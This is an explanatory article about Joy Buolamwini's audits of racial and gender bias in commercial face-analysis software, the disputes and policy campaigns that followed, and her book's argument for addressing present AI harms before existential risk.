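# Joy Buolamwini on algorithmic bias, present AI harms and existential risk

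## How Buolamwini measured bias in face analysis software

Joy Buolamwini is a Canadian-American computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) in 2016 to expose and reduce harms from artificial intelligence. She became known as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab for tests in which commercial face analysis software failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She has since become a leading voice in the debate over which AI harms to address first, and her authority in it comes largely from having measured one of those harms herself. Some people who work on AI give priority to existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Buolamwini gives priority to the people AI systems already harm or may soon harm, whom she calls the "excoded". She makes this case most fully in her 2023 book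 *Unmasking AI*.

She was born in Edmonton in 1990 to Ghanaian parents, spent her early years in Ghana and grew up in Mississippi and Tennessee. At Georgia Tech, where she earned a computer science degree in 2012, she had to program a social robot named Simon to play peekaboo. She told the podcast Design Matters that the robot could not detect her face, so she tested the code on a light-skinned roommate and handed in the assignment. She later worked on survey software for a public health programme in Ethiopia, spent a Fulbright year teaching young Zambians to build mobile apps, and went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, where she earned a master's degree in learning and technology in 2014. She received a second master's from MIT in 2017 and a doctorate there in 2022. She is now a fellow at Oxford. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global 'Coded Bias' World Tour*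 (2026) describes the year she spent touring six continents with *Coded Bias*, the 2020 documentary that follows her research.

### The white mask and the coded gaze

The peekaboo problem came back in her first year at MIT. For a class on turning science fiction into objects, she built the Aspire Mirror, a half-silvered mirror laid over a screen. A webcam and off-the-shelf software tracked the viewer's face so that the screen could overlay an animal or a quotation on the reflection. In an essay from a 2019 exhibition catalogue, which Google Arts & Culture carries online, she recalls that the software kept losing track of her face. As a last resort she put on a white Halloween mask, and a lion appeared over her reflection. When she took the mask off, the tracking stopped. The software worked for her lighter-skinned colleagues, and she used a lighter-skinned volunteer when she had to show the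 project in public. A second project built on the same code, which let people paint a wall by moving their faces, had the same fault.

The software failed at face detection, the step where a program decides whether a picture contains a face. People often confuse the two tasks that follow. Facial analysis guesses an attribute of a face, such as gender or age, without identifying the person. Facial recognition matches a face to an identity, either by checking one claimed identity or by searching many.

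The mask incident is weak evidence because it involved one person and one program, with no record of the lighting. Later testing found a much smaller gap in the same direction. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial detectors on deliberately corrupted photographs and found an average error of 8.5% for lighter-skinned people and 9.7% for darker-skinned people. The gap held in every combination of age and gender except feminine-presenting people aged 45 to 64. Dim light increased the error for both skin types.

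Buolamwini calls the underlying problem the coded gaze. Her 2018 newspaper article *When the Robot Doesn’t See Dark Skin* defines it as the "priorities and prejudices", conscious or not, of the people who design AI systems, as reflected in what those systems do. In *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she told the journalist Mosley that it is related to the "male gaze" and the "white gaze". This can happen without a bigoted programmer. If a team tests its product only on its own members and finds that it works, the software already reflects who is on the team.

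For a while she treated all this as a nuisance. By her account in the catalogue essay, a 2016 Georgetown Law report changed her mind. It found that police could search the faces of more than 117 million American adults with systems nobody had audited for accuracy. She told the mask story in a TED talk that year. She expected someone to check the story, so she ran her TED profile picture through several companies' products. Most did not find a face, and the ones that did labelled her male.

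### Evocative and algorithmic audits

*Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), Buolamwini's doctoral thesis, compares two methods she used. An algorithmic audit tests a system from outside and compares its outputs across groups of people. It can establish a pattern of discrimination, but its numbers lack context, and she argues that they do not by themselves show the harm to people or move anyone to act. An evocative audit shows the system failing on particular people, so that an audience feels the harm. It depends on what she calls a counter-demo, which shows a failure of the system instead of the carefully chosen successes presented at a company's launch event.

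Buolamwini's main example is *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* (2018), a spoken-word video that takes its title from Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech. It sets a poem over screen recordings of commercial systems analysing photographs of Truth, Ida B. Wells, Shirley Chisholm, Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams. In an extract from *Unmasking AI* in Literary Hub, Buolamwini explains that her research intern Deborah Raji had first run the cast of the film *Black Panther* through five companies' systems. The results made visitors smile because film stars playing superheroes felt too far from ordinary life, so she and Raji turned to historical and living icons. Google's system returned "gentleman" for Truth, and another system labelled Williams male. A picture of Obama as a schoolgirl was tagged "toupee", and the software found no face in a picture of a young Winfrey.

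Buolamwini says she was collecting examples of what the technology could not do, so the video doesn't show how many photographs the same systems got right. She does not present it as a measurement. Her thesis treats the video as an audit that complements the one measuring error rates, by giving people a reason to care about those rates. *Voicing Erasure*, a later set of spoken pieces with the researcher Allison Koenecke and others, applies the same approach to speech recognition, which has the most trouble with speakers of African-American Vernacular English.

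### The Gender Shades design

The rate came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which began as her MIT master's thesis. The published version audited three companies' software for guessing whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Buolamwini's co-author, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's software was one of the three products audited. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 for writing a paper on the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism.

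Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru began with the photographs that researchers used to test face analysis software. They labelled the people in two standard sets by skin type and found that 79.6% of those in IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%), so a program could misclassify all of them and still be 95% accurate.

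So they built a new dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures with known names, and governments post their pictures under permissive licences. The six countries rank high for women's share of seats, which helped balance the dataset by gender, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits are also easy to analyse because people face the camera in decent light with a neutral expression or a smile, so a program that struggles on them would presumably do worse on street footage.

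Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six grades and was devised by dermatologists to classify skin and its risk of cancer. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the grades into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), because a grade judged from a photograph can easily be off by one. They labelled gender based on names, titles and appearance. Combining skin type and gender gave four intersectional subgroups, each containing between 21% and 30% of the faces.

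In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They included Face++, a Chinese company, because earlier research had found that recognition systems built in Asia and in the West each do better on faces from the local population. None of the three firms published accuracy figures for gender on any standard benchmark.

### What the numbers were

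The table gives the share of each group that each classifier got wrong. The head-counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Group | Faces (approx.) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
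| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft had the best overall result, but its figures show most clearly how an average can hide differences between groups. Its error rates correspond to misclassifying about 56 darker-skinned women, 19 darker-skinned men, 5 lighter-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Those 80 errors in 1,270 faces give the published error rate of 6.3%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 70% of the errors. A customer who knew only that the product was 93.7% accurate could not have known this. Separate results for gender and skin tone would not have revealed it either, because the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, well below the 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

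The arithmetic also settles a small puzzle in the paper. The authors define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, a term that normally refers to how many of a program's "female" verdicts are correct. The Microsoft counts add up only on a plainer reading, in which the figure is the share of women in the group whom the program called men. And one Face++ number looks like a slip. Error rates of 6.0% and 0.8% for lighter women and men cannot average out to the 4.7% that the paper gives for lighter faces together, when women are well under half of them. The result for darker-skinned women does not depend on it. (Buolamwini's catalogue essay puts the worst rate for darker-skinned women at 37%; the paper's figure is 34.7%.)

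Differences in photo quality, rather than skin type, could have explained the gap in error rates, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, and nearly all the Europeans were lighter-skinned. "Gender Shades" tested this by analyzing South Africa separately. Its portraits were the most consistent in pose and lighting, and 91 of its 437 members of parliament in the set were lighter-skinned. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of them and made no other mistakes. Face++ misclassified 36.0% and IBM 33.1%, and neither had an error rate above 5.7% for any other group. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is weak on its own because there were only about 27 of them. Still, Microsoft's classifier made no errors on them, when it would have made about six at the rate for darker-skinned women.

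### What the audit could not settle

The gender labels were binary because the products classified gender that way, and the companies did not document whether they meant biological sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender reductionist but used it because the products offered no alternative. The skin scale is also coarse, since three of its six grades can apply to people perceived as White, leaving three for everyone else. The figures describe the products as they were in spring 2017. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) retested the companies' products in 2018 and also tested Amazon's. Amazon objected that a proper audit must apply a confidence threshold, a certainty score below which the user discards the answer.

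Gender Shades tested only gender classification, not facial recognition, and this is the limit readers miss most often. The paper itself blurs the distinction by using "facial analysis" as a term that includes recognition, and one headline about the work, which Buolamwini quotes in her book, was "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, If You're a White Guy". Recognition accuracy also varies between groups. The paper cites research from 2012 which found that systems used by US police did worse on women, Black people and the young. But the error rates for one task do not carry over to the other. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) reports work by Qiu and colleagues in which a photograph with the wrong gender label was *less* likely to be part of a false match, where software takes two people for one, and more likely to be part of a missed match between two pictures of the same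 person. A false match is the error that can put an innocent person under suspicion. The 34.7% error rate in Gender Shades is therefore not anyone's chance of being wrongly identified.

### Why darker-skinned women?

Gender Shades measured a gap in accuracy but did not explain it. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, and that it might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. Several teams have since investigated this, and most of their findings support that caution.

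IBM, one of the audited firms, ran the most direct test of whether skin tone caused the errors. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the parliamentary set from scratch, with 1,204 portraits, and ran IBM's August 2018 classifier on it. The classifier correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. The researchers then changed only the brightness of the skin in each picture. If skin tone drove the errors, lightening the skin of the misclassified women should have corrected them, but it rarely did. Among 212 darker-skinned women, one method of lightening corrected 5 errors and a more realistic one corrected 9. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second.

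Hair length, a more plausible cause, did not fully explain the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women. Most of the misclassified women had short hair, and accuracy for darker-skinned women was 75% with short hair and 92% with long hair. But accuracy was higher for lighter-skinned women at both lengths, and it was still lowest for darker-skinned women when the team cropped out the hair and used classifiers that used only the face. Finally, the team looked for the smallest part of an image that would produce a classification of "female". The results pointed to lips, eyes and cheeks, often with make-up. The researchers suspect that training on photographs of celebrities led the software to associate women with a narrow range of faces wearing make-up.

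Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), several of them at Amazon Web Services, disagreed about the role of hair. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, they objected to measuring bias by sorting existing photographs into groups, because traits are correlated in such collections. Almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary set have short hair, they said. (Muthukumar and colleagues classed 46% of them as short-haired, so the two teams must have defined short hair very differently.) They instead generated artificial faces in matched grids that varied skin tone, hair length and other traits separately, and had people label the results. On those faces, hair length, age, gender and facial hair affected the error rate, but skin colour did not. The team tested two classifiers it had trained itself, not the commercial products. Those classifiers still showed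 the Gender Shades pattern on a replica of the parliamentary set.

Both experiments found that skin tone alone has little effect, but neither finding removes the gap. They tested whether a program would change its verdict if only a woman's skin were lighter, which is a different question from the one Buolamwini asked. The answer matters a good deal to an engineer looking for the fault, but much less to the woman, because the program misreads her whether the cause is her skin or another feature, such as her hair or cheekbones.

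In the catalogue essay, Buolamwini attributed the accuracy gap to skewed training data, "largely pale and male", which suggests that balanced data would close it. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) tested this by training five neural networks on a collection roughly balanced by race and gender. Black women still had the lowest accuracy on every network, averaging 74.9%. One badly performing network lowers that average, but on the other four Black women scored between 80% and 84%, while White women scored about 90% or higher. Training on a skewed collection instead cut the average for Black women to 60.6%. Krishnan and colleagues blame the skew, but that collection was also about an eighth of the size, and Black faces made up a *larger* share of it (27% against 14%), so the drop is weak evidence about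 racial imbalance in particular. They suspect that differences in facial structure explain the gap that remained after balancing, but their evidence, a clustering exercise with 68 landmark points per face, is suggestive at best. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown which features a training set would need to cover properly to bring darker-skinned women level with everyone else.

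## Amazon's objections and the campaigns to restrict facial recognition

Buolamwini and Gebru warned the companies about the accuracy gap before going public, much as security researchers do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the Gender Shades paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the company names removed. The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. IBM had updated its classifier by then, and she presented its new results alongside her own.

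IBM released a new version 66 days after the December warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Raji ran the test again. They added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to the first audit. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest subgroup error rates.

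| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 points | 31.4% |

Amazon's classifier made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. IBM's and Face++'s classifiers had roughly the same error rates a year earlier.

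There is good evidence that the audit caused the three named companies to improve. The updates came soon after the warning, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades in announcing theirs, and the largest gains were for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group, though, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. A company could also have tuned its product to the benchmark. Buolamwini had not shared the photographs, but the paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the set, and IBM did. The companies clearly improved on her benchmark, but it is less certain that their products improved as much on other photographs.

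### The dispute with Amazon

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud-computing division, replied for the company in a blog post, which Biometric Update summarises in *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made similar points in *Note to Press*, which criticised the newspapers as much as the study.

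Wood's main complaint was that the study had tested gender classification while the coverage was about facial recognition. He was right that these are separate services in Rekognition, with different underlying technology and training data. ITIF went further and was too quick to call the link to policing bizarre, arguing that police do not use software to work out the gender of people they meet. Buolamwini answered that a gender label can narrow a search for a suspect, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), prepared for a House oversight hearing that May, cites an Intercept investigation which reported that IBM had given New York police tools to search video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair.

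In April 2019 a group of AI researchers took Buolamwini's side in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019) quotes their central claim, that bias in one system is "cause for concern in the other". That seems about right. Gender Shades gave people a reason to test recognition software, but it could not replace those tests.

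The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran that test and published it in December 2019. It covered 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry. When software checked a face against a single claimed identity, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for Caucasian ones, depending on the algorithm. African-American women often had the highest rate. The results showed a racial gap in recognition itself, but some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap, so the problem was not built into the technology. NIST did not test Amazon's software, so the size of Amazon's gap remained unknown. Wood had argued that NIST's test could not handle Rekognition because Rekognition combines several models.

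Amazon had a better argument about confidence thresholds. Rekognition's documentation recommends a threshold of 99% wherever a wrong classification could hurt someone. Buolamwini and Raji applied none and took whichever label scored higher. A threshold can greatly lower the measured error rate. IBM tested its own updated classifier on a copy of the benchmark and reported a 3.46% error rate on darker-skinned women when it counted only answers above 99%. The re-test found 16.97%. (ITIF cites the same two figures but wrongly attributes the second to the first audit, where IBM's figure was 34.7%.) IBM's own researchers, Muthukumar and colleagues, got 17.5% on their rebuilt set, which supports the re-test figure, so the threshold probably explains most of the difference. But a threshold removes errors by withholding answers, and IBM's 3.46% does not show how many darker-skinned women were left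 out because the software was unsure about them.

Buolamwini also replied that a high score can mean the software is confident in a falsehood, and that many users never change the default settings. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, then supported her second point, telling Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office was describing recognition, so its statement does not confirm the 31.37% figure for gender, but it does undercut the claim that the recommended settings protect the public. The office later added that it used matches only as leads, and its systems analyst Chris Adzima told O'Brien that the software's bias did not carry over because a human made the final decision. But if the software wrongly suggests people from one group more often, officers start with more innocent people from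 that group on their list.

Amazon's complaint about timing was fairer. Buolamwini and Raji tested Rekognition in August 2018, Amazon updated it in November, and the results came out in January 2019, so newspapers described an old version as if it were current. Wood said Amazon had since tested 12,000 images from six ethnicities and found no significant difference in gender accuracy. He also said it had compared parliamentary photographs with a large face collection at a 99% threshold and found no false matches. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had not published the make-up of its test set and that some customers might still be running the old version. Without results for women and men within each ethnicity, nobody outside Amazon could tell whether the gap she had found was gone. Each side also accused the other of not listening. Buolamwini had emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive,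 in the summer of 2018, and Wood said the researchers had ignored Amazon's offers to work together.

### Gaps in more recent software

Facial recognition software has improved since 2019. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security reported that its airport face-matching tools were more than 99% accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Like Microsoft's 93.7% in the first audit, that is an overall figure and does not show whether accuracy differs between groups.

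*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, gives error rates by group. In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) quote its results for the algorithm that airport checkpoints used in 2024. West Africans had the highest rate of missed matches, at 0.21%, which was 1.09 times the average, or about 21 failures per 10,000 travellers instead of 19. The gap in false matches was wider. West African women aged 65 and over had 5.36 times the rate of Central American males aged 12 to 20, the group with the lowest rate.

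The second ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how common false matches are, so it isn't necessarily worse than the first. The effect of a false match also depends on the task. When a checkpoint camera compares a traveller with a passport photo, a false match lets an impostor through, whereas in a watch-list search it casts suspicion on the wrong person. The fivefold gap isn't directly comparable with NIST's tenfold to hundredfold range, because it comes from one algorithm and NIST's range comes from many. For a genuine traveller at a checkpoint, the racial gap in missed matches is now very small. The gap in false matches remains, and these figures don't cover the weaker products that a shop or a police force might buy.

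### From correcting errors to limiting use

Buolamwini's objections went beyond accuracy, so better software would not have answered them all. In her 2018 New York Times article, though, she was still mainly asking for the software to be corrected. She discussed HireVue, whose software rated job applicants from video interviews, and urged employers to check it for bias or risk lawsuits under civil rights law. Her 2019 article for Time had a headline about how to solve AI's bias problem.

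By then she was also asking companies to rule out some uses. In late 2018 AJL and Georgetown Law's privacy centre launched the Safe Face Pledge. Signatories promised to forbid lethal uses of facial analysis and recognition, address bias, be open about how they used the technology and write these commitments into their business practices. Very few vendors signed. Buolamwini told Congress in May 2019 that several of the best-known had declined when approached directly, and she took this as evidence that the industry would not regulate itself.

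In that testimony she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and other facial analysis until regulations were in place. She cited the technology's errors. Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, received death threats after facial recognition misidentified her as a suspect in the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. South Wales Police had reported that 91% of its system's alerts pointed to the wrong person. Buolamwini also argued that "regardless of accuracy" authoritarian governments, advertisers and personal enemies could abuse these tools. Greater accuracy makes some abuses easier, such as using a camera network to follow a protester home or picking people out by race.

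Correcting the errors raised a problem of consent. IBM responded to Gender Shades partly by building a more diverse collection of a million faces, and its chief scientist told O'Brien that the relationship with Buolamwini had been "very fruitful". The pictures came from Flickr users who had posted them under open licences and did not know they would be used in a facial recognition dataset. Buolamwini's testimony asked for explicit consent before companies use facial analysis in consumer products, which is hard to reconcile with collecting faces this way.

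In a second *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), to another House committee that June, she described the exclusion overhead, the extra time and effort people spend when a system was not designed for people like them. Error rates do not measure this harm. A transgender Uber driver reported more than 100 identity checks in 18 months and had to pull over to take a photograph for each one. Uber eventually deactivated the driver's account.

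Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview quoted by Biometric Update that a ban on all government use "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect", because the technology can help diagnose rare diseases and find missing children. Delhi's High Court and local reporters had questioned how well his example of missing children was working. Smith's argument has force against a total ban, but less against Buolamwini's proposal for a pause on police use that Congress could end by passing rules.

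In May 2020 she and three other computer scientists, Erik Learned-Miller, Vicente Ordóñez and Jamie Morgenstern, proposed a federal office to write such rules. Their white paper, *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, modelled it on the Food and Drug Administration. The office would sort uses of the technology by risk and set stricter requirements for the riskier ones. Makers would have to state what a product was for and show that it worked for that purpose, as drug companies do. Congress has not created such an office.

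### The company withdrawals of 2020

Weeks later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until a federal law governed it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

Buolamwini contributed to these decisions but did not cause them, whereas she did cause the product updates. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned against Rekognition since 2018 and had run its own test of it, and Amazon's employees and some of its shareholders had objected to the sales. Gender Shades gave these campaigns evidence. The shareholders' letter cited it, as did letters from Kamala Harris, then a senator, to the FBI and two other federal agencies. But the companies had known about the findings for more than a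 year and acted only when the protests began. Their decisions had a limited effect on policing because specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling the technology. Buolamwini also contributed to the local bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville without being their cause, as they owed a great deal to ACLU organising.

The documentary *Coded Bias* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and later reached a far larger audience on Netflix. Besides Buolamwini, it follows Brooklyn tenants who fought their landlord's plan for a facial recognition entry system. She had raised their case in her May 2019 testimony.

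AJL also worked to make audits routine. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveyed people who audit AI systems and recommended that the law require independent audits and publication of their main findings. A 2022 report on bug bounties considered whether companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws could pay them to find harmful bias too. AJL had meanwhile worked with the cosmetics brand Olay to audit a skin-advice tool, which turned out to work better on lighter skin. It also runs Drag vs AI workshops, where people use make-up to try to confuse facial recognition.

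### Tax accounts and airport checkpoints

In January 2022 AJL joined two other campaign groups, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, in opposing a plan by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The plan would have required taxpayers to verify their faces through a private company, ID.me, to use their online accounts. The groups started a petition and lobbied Congress, where members of both parties also objected. The IRS dropped the requirement in February, and AJL can claim some of the credit. But the IRS kept ID.me as an option and offered a video interview to people who did not want a face scan.

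The airport campaign has had less success. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US security checkpoints, used facial recognition at 16 airports when AJL began collecting travellers' accounts in 2023, and at more than 250 by May 2025. Buolamwini and colleagues analysed 420 responses about flights from March 2024 onwards. Only 4 people said an officer had asked for their consent, and 74% said they had received no clear information about the programme. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded and 29 did not. Some said officers had told them that the scan was mandatory or that it was too late to refuse.

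AJL recruited respondents through its website, newsletters and social media, so they were probably more wary of face scans than most passengers. Van der Velde (2026) points out in *TSA's face scan is two programs* that the 99% who were not told aloud that they could refuse are not a random sample of travellers. Still, if officers had routinely told people, more than 4 in 420 would presumably have said so. PCLOB's staff also found that TSA had applied its opt-out policies inconsistently. The survey is good evidence that the right to refuse often fails in practice, though it can't show how often.

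TSA was running two facial recognition programmes in late 2026. Touchless ID, at 65 airports, is for travellers who sign up, and it compares their faces with photographs the government already holds. The other programme is the default at ordinary checkpoints, where a machine reads the traveller's identity document and a camera checks their face against the photograph on it. According to TSA's fact sheet, these machines are at about 350 airports. Adults can decline the photograph without losing their place in the queue, and TSA does not photograph under-18s. Inserting the document switches on the camera, so van der Velde advises saying no before handing it over. If a traveller declines, the machine still scans the document, but the officer compares it with their face by eye. Miller (2026), in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, says refusing will almost certainly bring no major repercussions.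 If the software fails to match someone, TSA says the officer uses the standard identity check. Border controls have separate rules, and since December 2025 the government has been able to require photographs of non-citizens there.

Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, reports that a government audit in September 2026 found that the checkpoint machines' supplier could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. Declining the photograph doesn't protect travellers from this, because the machine still scans their documents. TSA accepted the auditors' privacy recommendations.

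AJL wants TSA to halt the programme, and its summary of *Comply To Fly?* says any future scheme Congress approves should be opt-in. The full report cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of firmer limits and describes it as prohibiting live facial recognition in public spaces. That overstates the law, which restricts police use but allows exceptions, such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. In the United States, members of Congress from both parties have tried since 2023 to pause the airport programme. They had not succeeded by August 2026, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*.

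## Her case for putting present harms before existential risk

Most of Buolamwini's campaigns concerned software that analyzes faces. By the time her book came out in October 2023, public debate had shifted to chatbots and to whether a future system might kill everyone. In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Buolamwini replied that policy should start with the people AI already hurts.

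In *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini describes how she went from being an engineer who saw critics of technology as "necessary nuisances" to being a critic herself. The book applies her idea of the coded gaze to more than face software. She argues that institutions treat the outputs of AI systems as objective, and that the people with the least money and power suffer most from the mistakes. She wants anyone proposing an AI system to ask first whether it is needed, and she wants the people subject to it to be able to refuse it and to get redress when it harms them.

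Strickland interviewed Buolamwini for an engineering magazine, and one of the five questions in the printed version was about existential risk. In *Why AI should move slow and fix things*, Strickland found *Unmasking AI* interesting as autobiography and useful to AI researchers as a reminder that default settings are not neutral and that convenient datasets can be full of ethical and legal problems. The trade magazine Booklist gave the book a starred review in its *Book Review* (2023), and the publisher describes it as a national bestseller.

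### The excoded

The word "excoded" is a play on "excluded", and many of Buolamwini's examples are of people shut out of something. A hospital's triage software can leave a patient without care. A lender's program can refuse a loan, hiring software can discard a CV before anyone reads it, and a tenant-screening program can deny someone a home. In her introduction, she adds students whom exam software flagged as cheats, and Haitian and African asylum seekers left waiting because a US government app failed to verify their faces.

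She returns most often to the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Police were investigating a theft of watches, and facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's video to his driving licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When an officer showed him a picture of the thief, he said it looked nothing like him. According to Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, police told him that "the computer must have gotten it wrong" and let him go. It was the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false facial recognition match. Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

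The settlement changed what officers may do with a match and did not depend on better software, which supports Buolamwini's view that accuracy is only part of the problem. It came too late for Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when the same department arrested her for robbery and carjacking in 2023 after another false match. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that police held her for 11 hours and that she sued after the charges were dropped.

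Buolamwini uses the term "excoded" very broadly. In an interview with Syed (2023), *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she applied it to people in "endangered professions" and to Tom Hanks, whose likeness an advertiser had faked with generative AI. "We can all be excoded", she said. This breadth allows for a large coalition, but it means the term covers both a night in jail and an unauthorised advertisement. A count of the excoded would mean little without some ranking of the harms they had suffered.

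### Her argument, step by step

Her fullest statement on existential risk is a passage in the 2023 book, and it has five steps.

Buolamwini writes that AI systems that already do harm are more dangerous than hypothetical superintelligent ones "because they are real". This doesn't show that the present danger is greater, since a danger can be real and small. Her argument is much stronger as a claim about what people can know. Williams's arrest has a date and a police file, an auditor can test the program involved, and Detroit could write a rule to prevent a repeat. Nobody could examine a superintelligent system that way in 2023, because none existed.

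Buolamwini argues that attention is limited, so if hypothetical harms rank above existing ones, they will get more of the money and legislators' time. For example, a committee that spends its hearings on extinction has fewer left for tenant screening. This claim about how funders and governments behave could be tested against grant records and legislative calendars, but her book includes no figures.

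A company that believes its tools could end humanity can demonstrate that belief by not releasing them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while their companies went on releasing products. By this argument, if they believed the warning, they could have withheld those products, and if they didn't, legislators had less reason to change their priorities because of it. Olay had made Buolamwini a commitment of this kind before the audit of its skin-advice tool, telling her it would shut the tool down if nobody could make it fair. But such a tool is much easier to give up than a company's main product.

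AI does not have to be superintelligent to kill people. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill with very modest abilities, and so can a weapon that picks its own targets. Buolamwini told Syed that a video of a four-legged robot with a gun on its back haunted her sleep. She worries that such machines will mistake civilians for combatants, though she thinks they would be extremely dangerous even without any bias. She has pointed to armed forces that already use AI to select targets, knowing that civilians will die.

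Her remedy is a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, has sought for years. She says in the book that she does not oppose work to prevent fatal AI. People who fear superintelligence have also called for such a ban, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who both signed a 2015 open letter. She recalls reading about that letter as a student and being content to leave the matter to more senior scholars.

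**AI can "kill us slowly".** For this claim, Buolamwini borrows the idea of structural violence from Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped to found peace research. In a 1969 essay, Galtung defined violence by the gap between how people fare and how they could have fared. On his account, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because the medicine exists, whereas in the eighteenth century it was not, because nobody could have prevented it. Structural violence requires no attacker or intent. Buolamwini applies the idea to software that keeps people from health care, housing or work. A tenant-screening program might steer a family towards a polluted district, and the damage to their lungs would appear years later.

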